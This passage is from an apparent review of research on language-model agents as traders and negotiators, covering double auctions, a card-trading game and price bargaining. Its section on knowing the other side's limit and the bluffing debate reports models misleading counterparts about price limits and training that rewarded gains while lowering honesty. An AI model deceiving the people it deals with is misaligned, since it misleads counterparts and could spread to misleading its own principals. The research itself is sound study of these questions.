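Human traders in a double auction achieve efficiency, and their prices also converge. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that random traders' prices do not converge. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people and 1.74 with programs that estimated from past trades how likely an offer was to succeed. The range of random traders' prices can narrow towards the end of a period because the traders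 with the most to gain tend to have left by then, but prices vary widely again when the next period starts.

Gjerstad and Shachat also reject the sixth step. The operators of an exchange can refuse bids that a buyer has no money to pay, but they can't know what the good is worth to the buyer, so a buyer who never bids above that value is showing a minimal form of rationality. This seems right, and Sunder himself now writes of "weak forms of individual rationality". The point also matters for language models, because GPT-3.5 often misread its goal in NegotiationArena and many test programs let agents trade at a loss. An agent that reliably avoids losses has therefore shown some skill, though not much.

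The market rules in the original experiment were also unusually helpful to random traders. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, point out that every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so traders kept getting new chances to name a workable price. In their simulations with 200 traders, this rule led to an average of 91% of the possible gains from trade being realised. Without it, each trader acted only once and the share fell to 50%.

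Random traders fail in some other markets. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that their average price can be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. Adding simple learning brought the programs much closer to human results. Brewer and colleagues kept supply and demand from shrinking during a period by passing each used value or cost straight to another trader. This removed the narrowing of prices that the shrinkage causes at the end of a period. Prices still converged when people traded, but not when random traders did.

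*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still concludes that market outcomes depend mostly on market structure, and argues that rules matter even more when traders are software with opaque strategies. The objections limit this conclusion to certain kinds of market. They also suggest what to measure in a test of skill: whether prices settle down over several periods, who earns the profits, and what happens when supply and demand change.

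### Language models in Smith's double auction

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* provides this kind of evidence because Struski and colleagues recorded prices and individual offers as well as efficiency. Their 11 buyers and 11 sellers had reservation prices from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. Supply and demand balance at $2.00 with six trades. Each agent knew its own reservation price, the best current bid and ask, and the history of offers. The researchers ran each market ten times, with five rounds of up to 300 turns. The table gives the averages for the first and last rounds beside those from Smith's 1962 experiment. Price spread is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

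| Traders | Trades | Price spread | Realised share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |
| People | 5 → 6 | 11.8% → 3.5% | Not reported |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's results resembled the human pattern, and its final spread was still more than three times the human figure. The human figures come from a single classic experiment, so small differences from them mean little, but these gaps are large.

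The individual offers partly explain the results. The one-cent improvements described earlier were common in all three markets, but the models differed in when they accepted an offer. Gemini agents typically accepted when the gap between the best bid and ask was about $0.50, whereas the full GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost vanished. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns per round might have produced more trades.

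GPT-5.4 also made costly opening offers. Once one side had made the first offer, traders on the other side nearly always opened at their own reservation price, which would leave them no profit. They could have opened at a better price and conceded later.

The clearest sign of scripted behaviour is that buyers and sellers act differently. Supply and demand are mirror images in this market, so buyers and sellers face equivalent problems, and their instructions differ only in words such as "buy" and "sell" or "lowest" and "highest". Yet more than 90% of the improvements by GPT-5.4 mini's sellers were of one cent, while nearly 40% of those by its buyers exceeded $0.25. The payoffs can't explain this difference, so the model probably learned in training to associate the two roles with different behaviour.

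The experiment did not include random traders for comparison. They might well have realised more of the gains than GPT-5.4 did, but the results of LiCalzi and colleagues show how much random traders' performance depends on the details of the market program.

### Cattle Trade

A double auction gives traders few kinds of decision to make, whereas *CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) combines auctions, bluffing and long-term budgeting. It is adapted from the card game *Kuhhandel* and lasts 50 to 60 turns. Four players collect sets of four identical animals, worth from 10 points (chickens) to 1,000 (horses). The final score is the total value of a player's completed sets multiplied by their number, so three lower-value sets can beat two higher-value ones. Horses and cows score (1,000 + 800) × 2 = 3,600, while pigs, goats and sheep score (650 + 350 + 250) × 3 = 3,750.

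Players start with 90 coins on seven cards, two of which are worth zero, and nobody gives change. Whenever a donkey comes up for auction, every player receives money, with the amount rising from 50 for the first donkey to 500 for the fourth. On each turn, a player chooses between two actions:

- Auction the top card of the deck. The others bid, and the auctioneer either sells to the highest bidder or pays that bidder the same amount and keeps the animal. If nobody bids, the auctioneer gets it free.
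- Challenge a player who owns the same kind of animal. The challenger puts money cards face down, and the opponent sees how many there are but not their value. The opponent can take the money and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. In that case the two exchange their money, and whoever offered more wins the animal. If both own at least two, the winner takes two.

The zero cards make bluffing possible, because three face-down cards may be worth 150 coins or nothing. An offer of only zero cards loses to any counteroffer worth more than zero.

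Müller and Müller chose seven models for their low cost and tested them at low reasoning effort, with a prompt that gave the rules but no strategic advice. They also wrote three deterministic code agents. TrackerAgent counts the cards and estimates each opponent's money, then tries to bid just above what the others can afford. SetRaceAgent spends freely on animals that bring it closer to a full set. EconomyAgent limits its spending and tries not to enrich the leader.

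Of the 242 games, 60 were among models only, 168 had one model against three code agents, and 14 were extras with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main ranking uses 98 of the 242 games. An agent's skill rating in that ranking rises when it finishes ahead of highly rated opponents.

| Agent | Skill rating | Points per coin spent | Auctions with an overbid | Bids that raised its own bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
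| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 0% | 22% |
| TrackerAgent (code) | 28.7 | 1.55 | 0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 0.35% | 7% |
| SetRaceAgent (code) | 27.3 | 1.46 | 0% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 0.43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 0.49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 0.47% | 75% |
| EconomyAgent (code) | 22.1 | 0.78 | 0% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 0.87% | 9% |
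| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 1.20% | 79% |

TrackerAgent ranked above six of the seven models and SetRaceAgent above five. The ratings have margins of roughly three points or more, so the order near the top is uncertain. The models' results differed more in the games against code agents. These games have four players, so an average player would win 25% of them. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 50%, while the other four models with full results won between 0% and 14%.

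### How the models lost

Overbidding means bidding more money than one has. The prompt states how much money the agent has and warns that an overbidder who wins must reveal its cards before the auction restarts. A code agent avoids overbidding by comparing its bid with its money. The weaker models overbid more often, but even the worst did so in only 1.2% of auctions. Overbids are therefore more a sign of poor record-keeping than the main reason for a low score.

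An agent bids against itself when it raises its offer although nobody else has bid since its last one. DeepSeek once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds of bidding. Müller and Müller list this habit among the errors that code agents avoid, but in their own figures all three code agents did it in around 60% of their bids or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely did it and still finished ninth. Müller and Müller caution that a player may raise its own bid deliberately to discourage rivals, so the rate is weak evidence of skill unless the size of the raises is also known.

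Some models also started trades when they had no money. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did this when challenging an opponent for a goose, so a counteroffer of 10 coins beat it. Offering nothing can be a good bluff, but a sensible player first considers whether the opponent is likely to call it.

This is part of a more general failure to consider opponents' circumstances. Gemini 3 Flash bluffed with zeros against players who had no money and offered more than 500 coins to rich players for valuable animals, but the weaker models did not vary their offers in this way. TrackerAgent also adjusted its offers to opponents' estimated money, and it counted cards better than any model, though the models could see the same events.

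The best agents also changed their bids as the game progressed. Gemini 3 Flash bid on average about a quarter of a set's face value early in the game and about two and a half times face value late in the game. Bidding above face value late can be rational because a player's score is the total value of its sets multiplied by the number of sets. A player with two sets worth 1,000 points in total has a score of 2,000. Completing the goats, which have a face value of 350, raises the score to 1,350 × 3 = 4,050, a gain of 2,050 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite behaved in a scripted way, bidding about twice face value from start to finish.

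Points earned per coin spent tracked the ranking most closely. Müller and Müller conclude that rank was more closely associated with coherent play than with any single skill. Coherent play here means spending efficiently, staying within budget and changing bids with the phase of the game. But points per coin includes the final score, so it is bound to be high for agents that score well. The weakest model's flat bidding is more informative because it describes the agent's behaviour rather than the game's outcome.

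Some of the gap may come from the interface, because code agents receive exact data while models have to extract it from text and track it over many turns. Luck with the deck also strongly affects scores, and the winning model's scores had a standard deviation of about 4,000 points.

The ranking covers cheap models from early 2026, and Müller and Müller suggest testing frontier models with full reasoning budgets next. Stronger models have beaten simple rules elsewhere. In *TERMS-Bench*, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 took far more of the surplus than the one-line conceding rule did. In the GLEE competition, 25 accounts finished ahead of Srivastava and Aglan's program, though code may have run some of those accounts too. But the right simple rule can still be hard to beat. In Shi and colleagues' study, the stock-keeping program outearned four of the five models.

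### What each design device rules out

Code baselines rule out the possibility that the task needs no skill. A random trader is the simplest baseline, and a good rule written for the task is the hardest to beat. Beating a poor program proves little, so the choice of baseline matters. Results can also change with the scenario, so testing only one can mislead. In *BLAST* (2026), where agents trade radio spectrum, language models achieved 65% efficiency in second-price auctions, against 55% for a simple program. In another scenario, they achieved 71% against the program's 75%.

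When researchers know the true values, they can rule out an easy market as the only reason for a high profit. They can also judge an offer separately from its outcome, since a good offer can be refused through bad luck.

Swapping roles controls for advantages that come from the role itself. If agent A sells to B and then B sells to A with the same values and turn order, neither can gain on balance from moving last or having more room to bargain. In a market like Smith's, where the buyers' and sellers' positions mirror each other, a swap can also reveal habits triggered by the words "buyer" and "seller".

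Good results in self-play may depend on a convention that copies of one model share. For example, two copies that always split the difference will do well together. Cross-play tests this by pairing different models. *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game in which agents trade and invest, ranks models both ways. Strong models stayed competitive when they played with other models, so their high self-play scores did not come only from playing against similar agents. A model can still lose its advantage in mixed games if it overpays or accepts trades that look good only in isolation.

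Researchers can check for memorised solutions by rewording or renumbering a game. For a bidder who values an item at 80, the textbook answer in a second-price auction is to bid 80, because the winner pays the runner-up's bid. If researchers change one line so that the winner pays its own bid, an agent that still bids 80 is repeating a memorised answer, since that bid can never earn a profit. Against a single rival whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best bid is now 40, for an average profit of 40 × 0.4 = 16.

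Rewording a game leaves its payoffs the same, so a skilled agent should usually play the same way. But if the opponents also read the new wording, and a story about friends makes them more cooperative, it can be sensible for the agent to respond to the story.

Researchers rule out luck and differences between opponents by replaying a market with the same values and turn order, changing only one price, instruction or agent. They can test agents that trade for real people in the same way, by rerunning a whole trading floor with one participant's model replaced.

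Changing the market during a run tests adaptation more directly. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), a simple learning program needed the equivalent of about 40 days to find good prices for electricity, while language-model bidders traded well from the start. When the researchers changed the market, the program had to learn again, but the language-model bidders adjusted at once, which they could not have done by always bidding a fixed price.

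### Scripted and live opponents

Many of these devices are easiest to use with scripted opponents, which behave the same way every time and cost almost nothing to run. But an agent can learn the script. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to search for strategies that beat a market of simple traders who never adapt. They found profitable strategies even when no simple trader could gain by switching to another of the simple strategies. A high score against such opponents may therefore reflect knowledge of their weaknesses.

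Exploiting a weakness is a kind of strategic skill, but it may not carry over to other opponents. In GLEE's price negotiations, Srivastava and Aglan's program often waited until the second-to-last round, then offered a price that left its opponent almost nothing. Opponents accepted 670 of 738 such offers over the season. Opponents who learned to expect this could refuse or make their own final offer first.

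Live opponents can adapt, as models running rival businesses do in Vending-Bench Arena, but every run is then different. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested whether a structured description of an opponent's behaviour helps an agent in GLEE games. They could not replay a game against the same opponent with a different policy, so they used both a simulator and live play. In the simulator, the description changed the agent's choice of strategy in all three types of game but raised the average score only in price negotiation. In live play, the estimated gains ranged from 1.9 to 5.9 percentile points, but all three margins of error included zero.

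Srivastava and Aglan tested one change to a bargaining program in both replayed and live games. They replayed thousands of recorded games with the modified program, using a statistical model to predict opponents' responses where the record did not show them. They also ran modified and unmodified copies at the same time in the live competition for 45 hours, so that all copies faced the same changing mix of opponents. The version that opened with even splits lost in both tests, but the loss was about twice as large in the replay. Even with roughly 8,000 live games per copy, the margin of error was about a third of the measured loss.

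## Bargaining over a price

An agent bargaining over a single price decides what to offer first, how quickly to concede, when to accept and when to leave. These decisions all depend on the other side's reservation price, which the agent usually can't see. It has to infer that price from the offers the other side makes and refuses, and the other side has good reason to hide it.

### From the opening offer to the last one

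Take again the seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. The best single offer was 70, for an average profit of 15. Now suppose that the seller can make a second offer after a refusal, and that the buyer accepts any price below its value. The seller should ask for 80 first and then 60. A third of buyers pay 80, another third pay 60, and the average profit is

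(1/3) × 40 + (1/3) × 20 = 20.

If the seller makes ten offers, falling in equal steps from about 95 to about 45, the average profit rises to 27, close to the 30 that the trade is worth on average. Buyers who value the good more pay more for it, which economists call price discrimination. The opening price can be too high for most buyers because it leaves room for lower offers, and the seller learns from each refusal that the buyer's value is below the last price.

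This works only if buyers are impatient or naive. A buyer who expects the price to fall to 60, and loses nothing by waiting, refuses 80 even if the good is worth 100 to it. If every buyer waits, the seller learns nothing from a refusal, the best final price is 70 again and the average profit returns to 15. More patient buyers also got lower prices in a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues cite.

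Negotiation researchers call the opening offer an anchor, because people's later offers tend to stay close to the first number they hear. A skilled buyer should treat an asking price only as evidence about the seller's cost. If sellers usually ask twice their cost, an asking price of 90 suggests a cost of about 45, so the buyer can open below 45 and expect to settle somewhat above it.

At the deadline, an agent should accept any offer better than its reservation price, since refusing earns nothing. This favours whoever makes the last offer. Leaving early makes sense if talking is costly, if another trading partner is available, or if the agent concludes that no profitable price exists. An agent must also keep to its limit under pressure. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone, a "discount" on the typical price of $1,000,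 although its user had hoped to spend $500.

### Fifteen thousand negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, had each of five models play buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings bargained over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, 400 of which had a profitable price. All five models date from 2025, although Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) calls them leading models in describing what appears to be this study.

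The table covers the listings with a profitable price. The concession rate is the share of the gap between an agent's current offer and its limit that the agent gives up per round. For example, a seller with a cost of 40 who lowers its price from 100 to 80 gives up 20 of the 60 between its price and its cost, a rate of 0.33.

| Model | Share of surplus: buyer / seller | Deal rate: buyer / seller | Opening price ÷ cost | Concession rate: buyer / seller |
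|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% / 77% | 98% / 96% | 3.04 | 0.47 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% / 73% | 97% / 92% | 2.06 | 0.51 / 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% / 58% | 94% / 95% | 2.07 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% / 50% | 94% / 92% | 1.97 | 0.52 / 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% / 58% | 86% / 95% | 2.14 | 0.67 / 0.54 |

OpenAI's o3 ranked first as both buyer and seller. As a buyer, it got 62% of the surplus against DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 12% when buying from o3.

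Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success as a seller to price discrimination. It opened high and then lowered its price, and buyers who resisted more paid less. Its share ranged from 68% against itself to 88% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Often, no buyer could have accepted the opening price. The simulator drew sellers' costs from 60% to 90% of an item's historical low price, so an opening price of three times the cost would be about 1.8 to 2.7 times the low. No buyer of a Craigslist item valued it at more than 2.1 times the low.

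The high concession rate also makes o3 look more generous than it is. If an item costs 100 and both models follow their averages, o3 asks for 304, then 192, 141 and 119, while Gemini 2.5 Pro asks for 206, then 160, 134 and 120. They end at nearly the same price, but o3's first three offers are higher.

A high opening price doesn't fully explain how much of the surplus a seller gets. As sellers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 opened about equally high, but Gemini took 73% of the surplus and GPT-4.1 took 58%. Gemini conceded more slowly and negotiated for about one round longer. The study covered only five models, which differ in many ways, so it can't show how much each behavior contributes. Researchers could find out by fixing the opening price and letting the model negotiate from there.

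All five models were given the same advice to open aggressively, so the advice alone can't explain why o3 opened so much higher than the rest. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), which had Claude agents trade employees' books, also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues argue that quick concessions reveal how much a buyer will pay. That explains why it got poor prices better than why it closed so few deals. A buyer that gives up two-thirds of the gap between its offer and its maximum price each round soon has little left to concede, so Gemini may have left while sellers were still lowering their prices. Its negotiations averaged 5.7 rounds out of a possible ten.

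When no profitable price existed, o3 as a buyer still persuaded some sellers to make a deal. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, but DeepSeek-V3 did so in only 0.5% and o3 never did. Yet DeepSeek-V3 captured the smallest share of the surplus as a seller, so getting a good price and refusing a bad one seem to be partly separate abilities.

### When toughness costs deals

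Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practised against GPT-4.1 and received rewards for their share of the surplus and for well-formed moves. The larger model's results as a seller against GPT-4.1 were as follows.

| Stage | Deal rate | Share of surplus per deal | Share over all cases |
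|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97% | 39% | 38% |
| After imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% |
| After practice | 99% | 40% | 40% |

After imitation training, the larger model bargained harder as a seller but earned less, because half of its negotiations failed. The same training raised its overall earnings as a buyer and the smaller model's in both roles, so tougher bargaining sometimes helped. Practice then reversed most of the change. The surplus reward was zero whether a model walked away or sold at a loss, so the models learned to close deals but not when to refuse them. After practice, the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 6.5% of cases where no profitable price existed, up from 0.25% after imitation.

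In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) found less support for toughness. Contestants in their competition wrote prompts for agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better. According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but reached more impasses. The two results are compatible because an agent can write warm messages and still open with a high price.

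Newer models do well against people too. In *PieArena* (2026), which uses negotiation cases from business schools, GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students.

### Skill, habit or role

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that reason better also bargain more alike. The study used three games from Bianchi and colleagues' NegotiationArena and six newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

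In the buyer-seller game, an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 20 games per role against each of the six models. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles.

In game theory, when values are private, many different pairs of strategies can be best replies to each other, so two models can bargain differently without either making a mistake. Ríos and colleagues instead expected rational agents to converge on the same strategy, so they treat these differences as evidence against rationality. Unequal profits against the same opponents are better evidence of unequal skill.

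In the multi-turn ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if they never agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 83 of 100 on average when it proposed to GPT-4.1 mini. The responder would have gained by accepting even 17 on the last turn, but it had several turns to ask for more.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also dominated the resource exchange when it moved first. The two players are told to "maximize their total resources" by swapping goods, and each player's payoff is the change in the number of items it holds. Swaps create no new items, so one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent that gives up two units of one good for one unit of another therefore loses, even if it values the one unit more. The result shows that some models gave away more items than they received, perhaps only because they understood the vague goal differently.

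The evidence on anchoring comes from 100 games that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played against themselves. Sellers' costs ranged from 20 to 40 and buyers' values from 60 to 80. Ríos and colleagues put each game's opening and final prices on a scale where the seller's cost was 0 and the buyer's value was 1. Games that opened higher on this scale tended to end higher, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. A correlation of 1 would mean that opening and final prices ranked the games in the same order.

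The correlation overstates how much the opening price affects the final price, because both positions are calculated from the same cost and value. Suppose that every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45, whatever the cost and value. With a cost of 20 and a value of 60, the positions of the opening and final prices are 0.75 and 0.63. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.13. The positions rise and fall together even though the opening price is always the same and so can't have caused any difference between the deals. Assigning opening prices at random would avoid this problem. It would also separate the effect of the opening price from that of the seller's cost, which influences both the opening price and the lowest price the seller will accept.

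Sellers with very different costs often opened at 50 or another multiple of five. Always opening at 50 is scripted behaviour in the sense used here. It happens to suit this test because the average cost is 30 and the average value is 70, so a price of 50 splits the average surplus evenly. If costs ranged from 45 to 65 instead, a seller that always opened at 50 would often open below its own cost.

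A similar habit could explain what Ríos and colleagues call each model's "strategic signature". They varied the surplus from 10 to 90 and found that sellers earned more than buyers when it was small and less when it was large. The switch came at about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They infer that Gemini values the item more highly when selling it, but the pattern could also arise because a seller that can't see the buyer's value can't raise its opening price to match it. If the seller's cost was always 40, selling at around 65 regardless of the buyer's value would produce Claude's switch at 50, and selling at around 72 would produce Gemini's at 65.

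In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, sellers took 63% of the surplus on average across the five models. Sellers always named the first price, so their advantage could come from moving first or from how models respond to the word "seller". The advantage also varied by model. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly, but o3 took 68% when selling to another copy of itself.

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro led as both buyers and sellers, so role can't explain their rank. Both models took a similar share of the surplus from cheap and expensive items, and o3's share as a seller depended on the buyer. These results suggest more skill than a fixed opening offer would require, but they don't prove that the models adapted. A seller that always asked for three times its cost and then halved the gap would also scale its prices, and would earn more from a buyer that gave in early.

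### Knowing the other side's limit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies agents that trade cheap groceries such as rice and soap, despite its title. The goods have no hidden defects. The only private facts are the agents' reservation prices, and a profitable price always exists. In each of up to six rounds, buyer and seller send a message and a price at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint.

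The experiment varied whether both agents knew both limits, only one did, or each knew only its own limit and the range of the other's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played against a copy of itself 80 times per condition.

With all five models, agents who knew both limits got less than half of the surplus, although theory suggests they should take most of it. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the surplus against informed sellers, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68% against informed buyers.

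The opening offers help explain this. Suppose rice costs the seller $1.80 and is worth $2.40 to the buyer. A buyer who knows only that the cost is between $1.20 and $2.10 may open at $1.30. If the seller opens at $2.30 and both concede at the same pace, they meet at $1.80, and the seller gains nothing. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of games, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides had full information. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more than they did under full information.

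Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because a party that can't give way forces the other to do so. But the uninformed agents did not choose their ignorance as a tactic, and a skilled informed seller would refuse to lower its price to meet their offers, so the result is mainly evidence of poor play by the informed side. It may also be specific to models playing against themselves, and an older 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did not show it.

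GPT-5.2 also rated the agents' messages on two scales from 0 to 4. The first measured honesty about one's own price limit, where 0 means outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true claims, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 complete openness. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The second measured credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 tending to trust them. Uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7. These averages don't show how often agents misled or believed each other. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum price about $1 above its true one.

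A second model that rated the same games ranked the experiments almost identically but distinguished lying from misleading differently. In the only check against human judgement, one of the researchers rated 20 games.

When a model bargains with a copy of itself, one copy's gain is the other's loss, so every model averages about half the surplus however honest it is. These games therefore can't show whether honesty lowers a model's profit, and comparing games with and without messages is more informative. Informed GPT-5.2 sellers sold below the even-split price by 18% of the surplus when the agents could talk and by 9.5% when they could not. Talking lowered the informed sellers' prices, so their misleading claims did not win them good deals.

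Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, rewarding it only for its own gains and not for lying itself. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by 45% of the surplus when it knew the seller's limit, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training it as a seller raised prices by 35% to 47%, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one of the two training methods, the seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money.

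In a separate comparison, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the surplus to 1% when there were no messages. Its profits therefore depended on what it said, though not necessarily on its false statements. When one model trained against itself as both buyer and seller, sellers got better prices but more deals failed, and total gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus.

### The dispute over bluffing

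Whether low honesty scores count as a failure depends partly on what a negotiator owes the other side. Defenders of a low-scoring negotiator can point out that some concealment is unavoidable. In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a sealed-offer game that the grocery experiment builds on. If the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, one equilibrium is for the buyer to bid ⅔*v* + 8.3 and the seller to ask ⅔*c* + 25. A buyer with a value of 80 bids 62, and a seller with a cost of 50 asks 58. Either would do worse on average by naming its true limit if the other kept to its strategy.

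Convention also supports letting an agent bluff about its limit. Experienced negotiators expect "I can't go below 80" to be a bluff and discount it. The American Bar Association's commentary on its rules for lawyers ordinarily doesn't treat such claims about acceptable terms as statements of material fact. An agent that reveals its principal's limit to a tough opponent may also be failing the person it works for.

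The equilibrium argument applies only to offers, so it covers less than it seems to. A seller who asks 58 for something that cost 50 is not making a claim about the cost. An agent can open high, concede slowly and decline to state its limit without saying anything false, and it would score around 2 for honesty. The models scored closer to 1, so they did more than withhold information.

False limits can also prevent trades. If a seller with a cost of 40 insists that it can't go below 80, a buyer with a value of 75 who believes the claim will leave, and the two lose a surplus of 35. High asks carry a similar risk. In the equilibrium above, traders make a deal only if the gain is at least 25, and they realise 84% of the possible gains.

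The convention also assumes that both parties know it. A shopper who faces a company's agent may take its claims literally, and the uninformed models in the grocery experiment were mildly credulous. The training results also raise the concern that a model rewarded for misleading others about its reservation price may learn to mislead them about other things. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not test whether their trained models also lied about the goods or to their own principals.

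Developers have not settled which bargaining tactics an agent may use. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has consulted law firms about how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. An experiment could at least measure how much a ban on bluffing costs the client, by running the same negotiations with an agent that may bluff about its limit and with one that may only refuse to reveal it, then comparing what each earns.

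## What agents know about each other's values

An agent can use information about the other side's values to find a trade that benefits both sides, which Erdogan and colleagues call value discovery. It can also use that information to judge how large a share of the gains it can demand, which they call value capture.

In the earlier examples, the seller has a cost of 40 and the buyer's value is anywhere from 40 to 100. The seller does best by making a single offer of 70, which half of all buyers refuse even though they value the item at more than the seller's cost. A seller who knows the buyer's exact value can ask for slightly less than that value, and every buyer accepts.

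| What the seller knows | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | 50% | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| The exact value | 100% | Almost 30 | Almost 0 | 30 |

When the seller knows the buyer's limit, the total gain rises by a third, but the buyer gets almost none of it. A buyer's agent therefore has good reason to keep the limit secret, even though secrecy lowers the pair's total gain by 7.5 on average. With several goods or several traders, agents' attempts to take a larger share can also reduce the total.

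### What theory predicts

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source of information more informative than another if a decision-maker who has it can achieve every expected loss achievable with the other. More information in this sense can't hurt a lone, ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore it. The same argument applies in a negotiation as long as the other side doesn't know what the agent has learned. If the other side finds out, or learns something itself, it may change its offers.

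Information that everybody receives can leave a group worse off. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed this for people who trade to protect themselves against risk. Suppose one farmer will harvest 200 sacks if the summer is wet and none if it is dry, while a neighbour will harvest 200 if it is dry and none if it is wet. If they agree in spring to share whatever grows, each is sure of 100 sacks. If somebody announces the weather before they agree, the farmer who expects a good harvest has no reason to share. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay an outsider who knew the future not to reveal it before they had traded.

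The conclusion can change when information improves what people produce. If the farmers hear the forecast in time to plant a crop that suits the weather, the larger harvest may outweigh the lost insurance.

Secrecy can also prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value and how likely the other's possible values are. If the two ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

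The difficulty is that making honesty worthwhile costs money. A buyer has no reason to understate its value if it pays exactly the seller's cost, whatever value it reports, and a seller has no reason to overstate its cost if it receives exactly the buyer's value. If an item costs the seller 50 and is worth 80 to the buyer, the buyer would pay 50 and the seller would receive 80, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 30.

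When both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the smallest sufficient subsidy averages 16.7 per pair, as much as all the possible gains from trade. Without a subsidy, even the best procedure leads to a sale only when the gain is at least 25. The sealed-offer equilibrium described earlier achieves this, so no unsubsidized procedure can average more than its 84% of the possible gains.

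The theorem assumes that values can fall anywhere within a range. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade.

Disclosing values removes the obstacle to efficient trade that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, but it also lets each side see how much it could demand. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger for language models.

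### Ten models and three levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, each model played against copies of itself. The researchers varied only the information about the other agents, keeping the rules, payoffs and instructions the same.

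| Market | Least | Coarse adds | Full adds |
|---|---|---|---|
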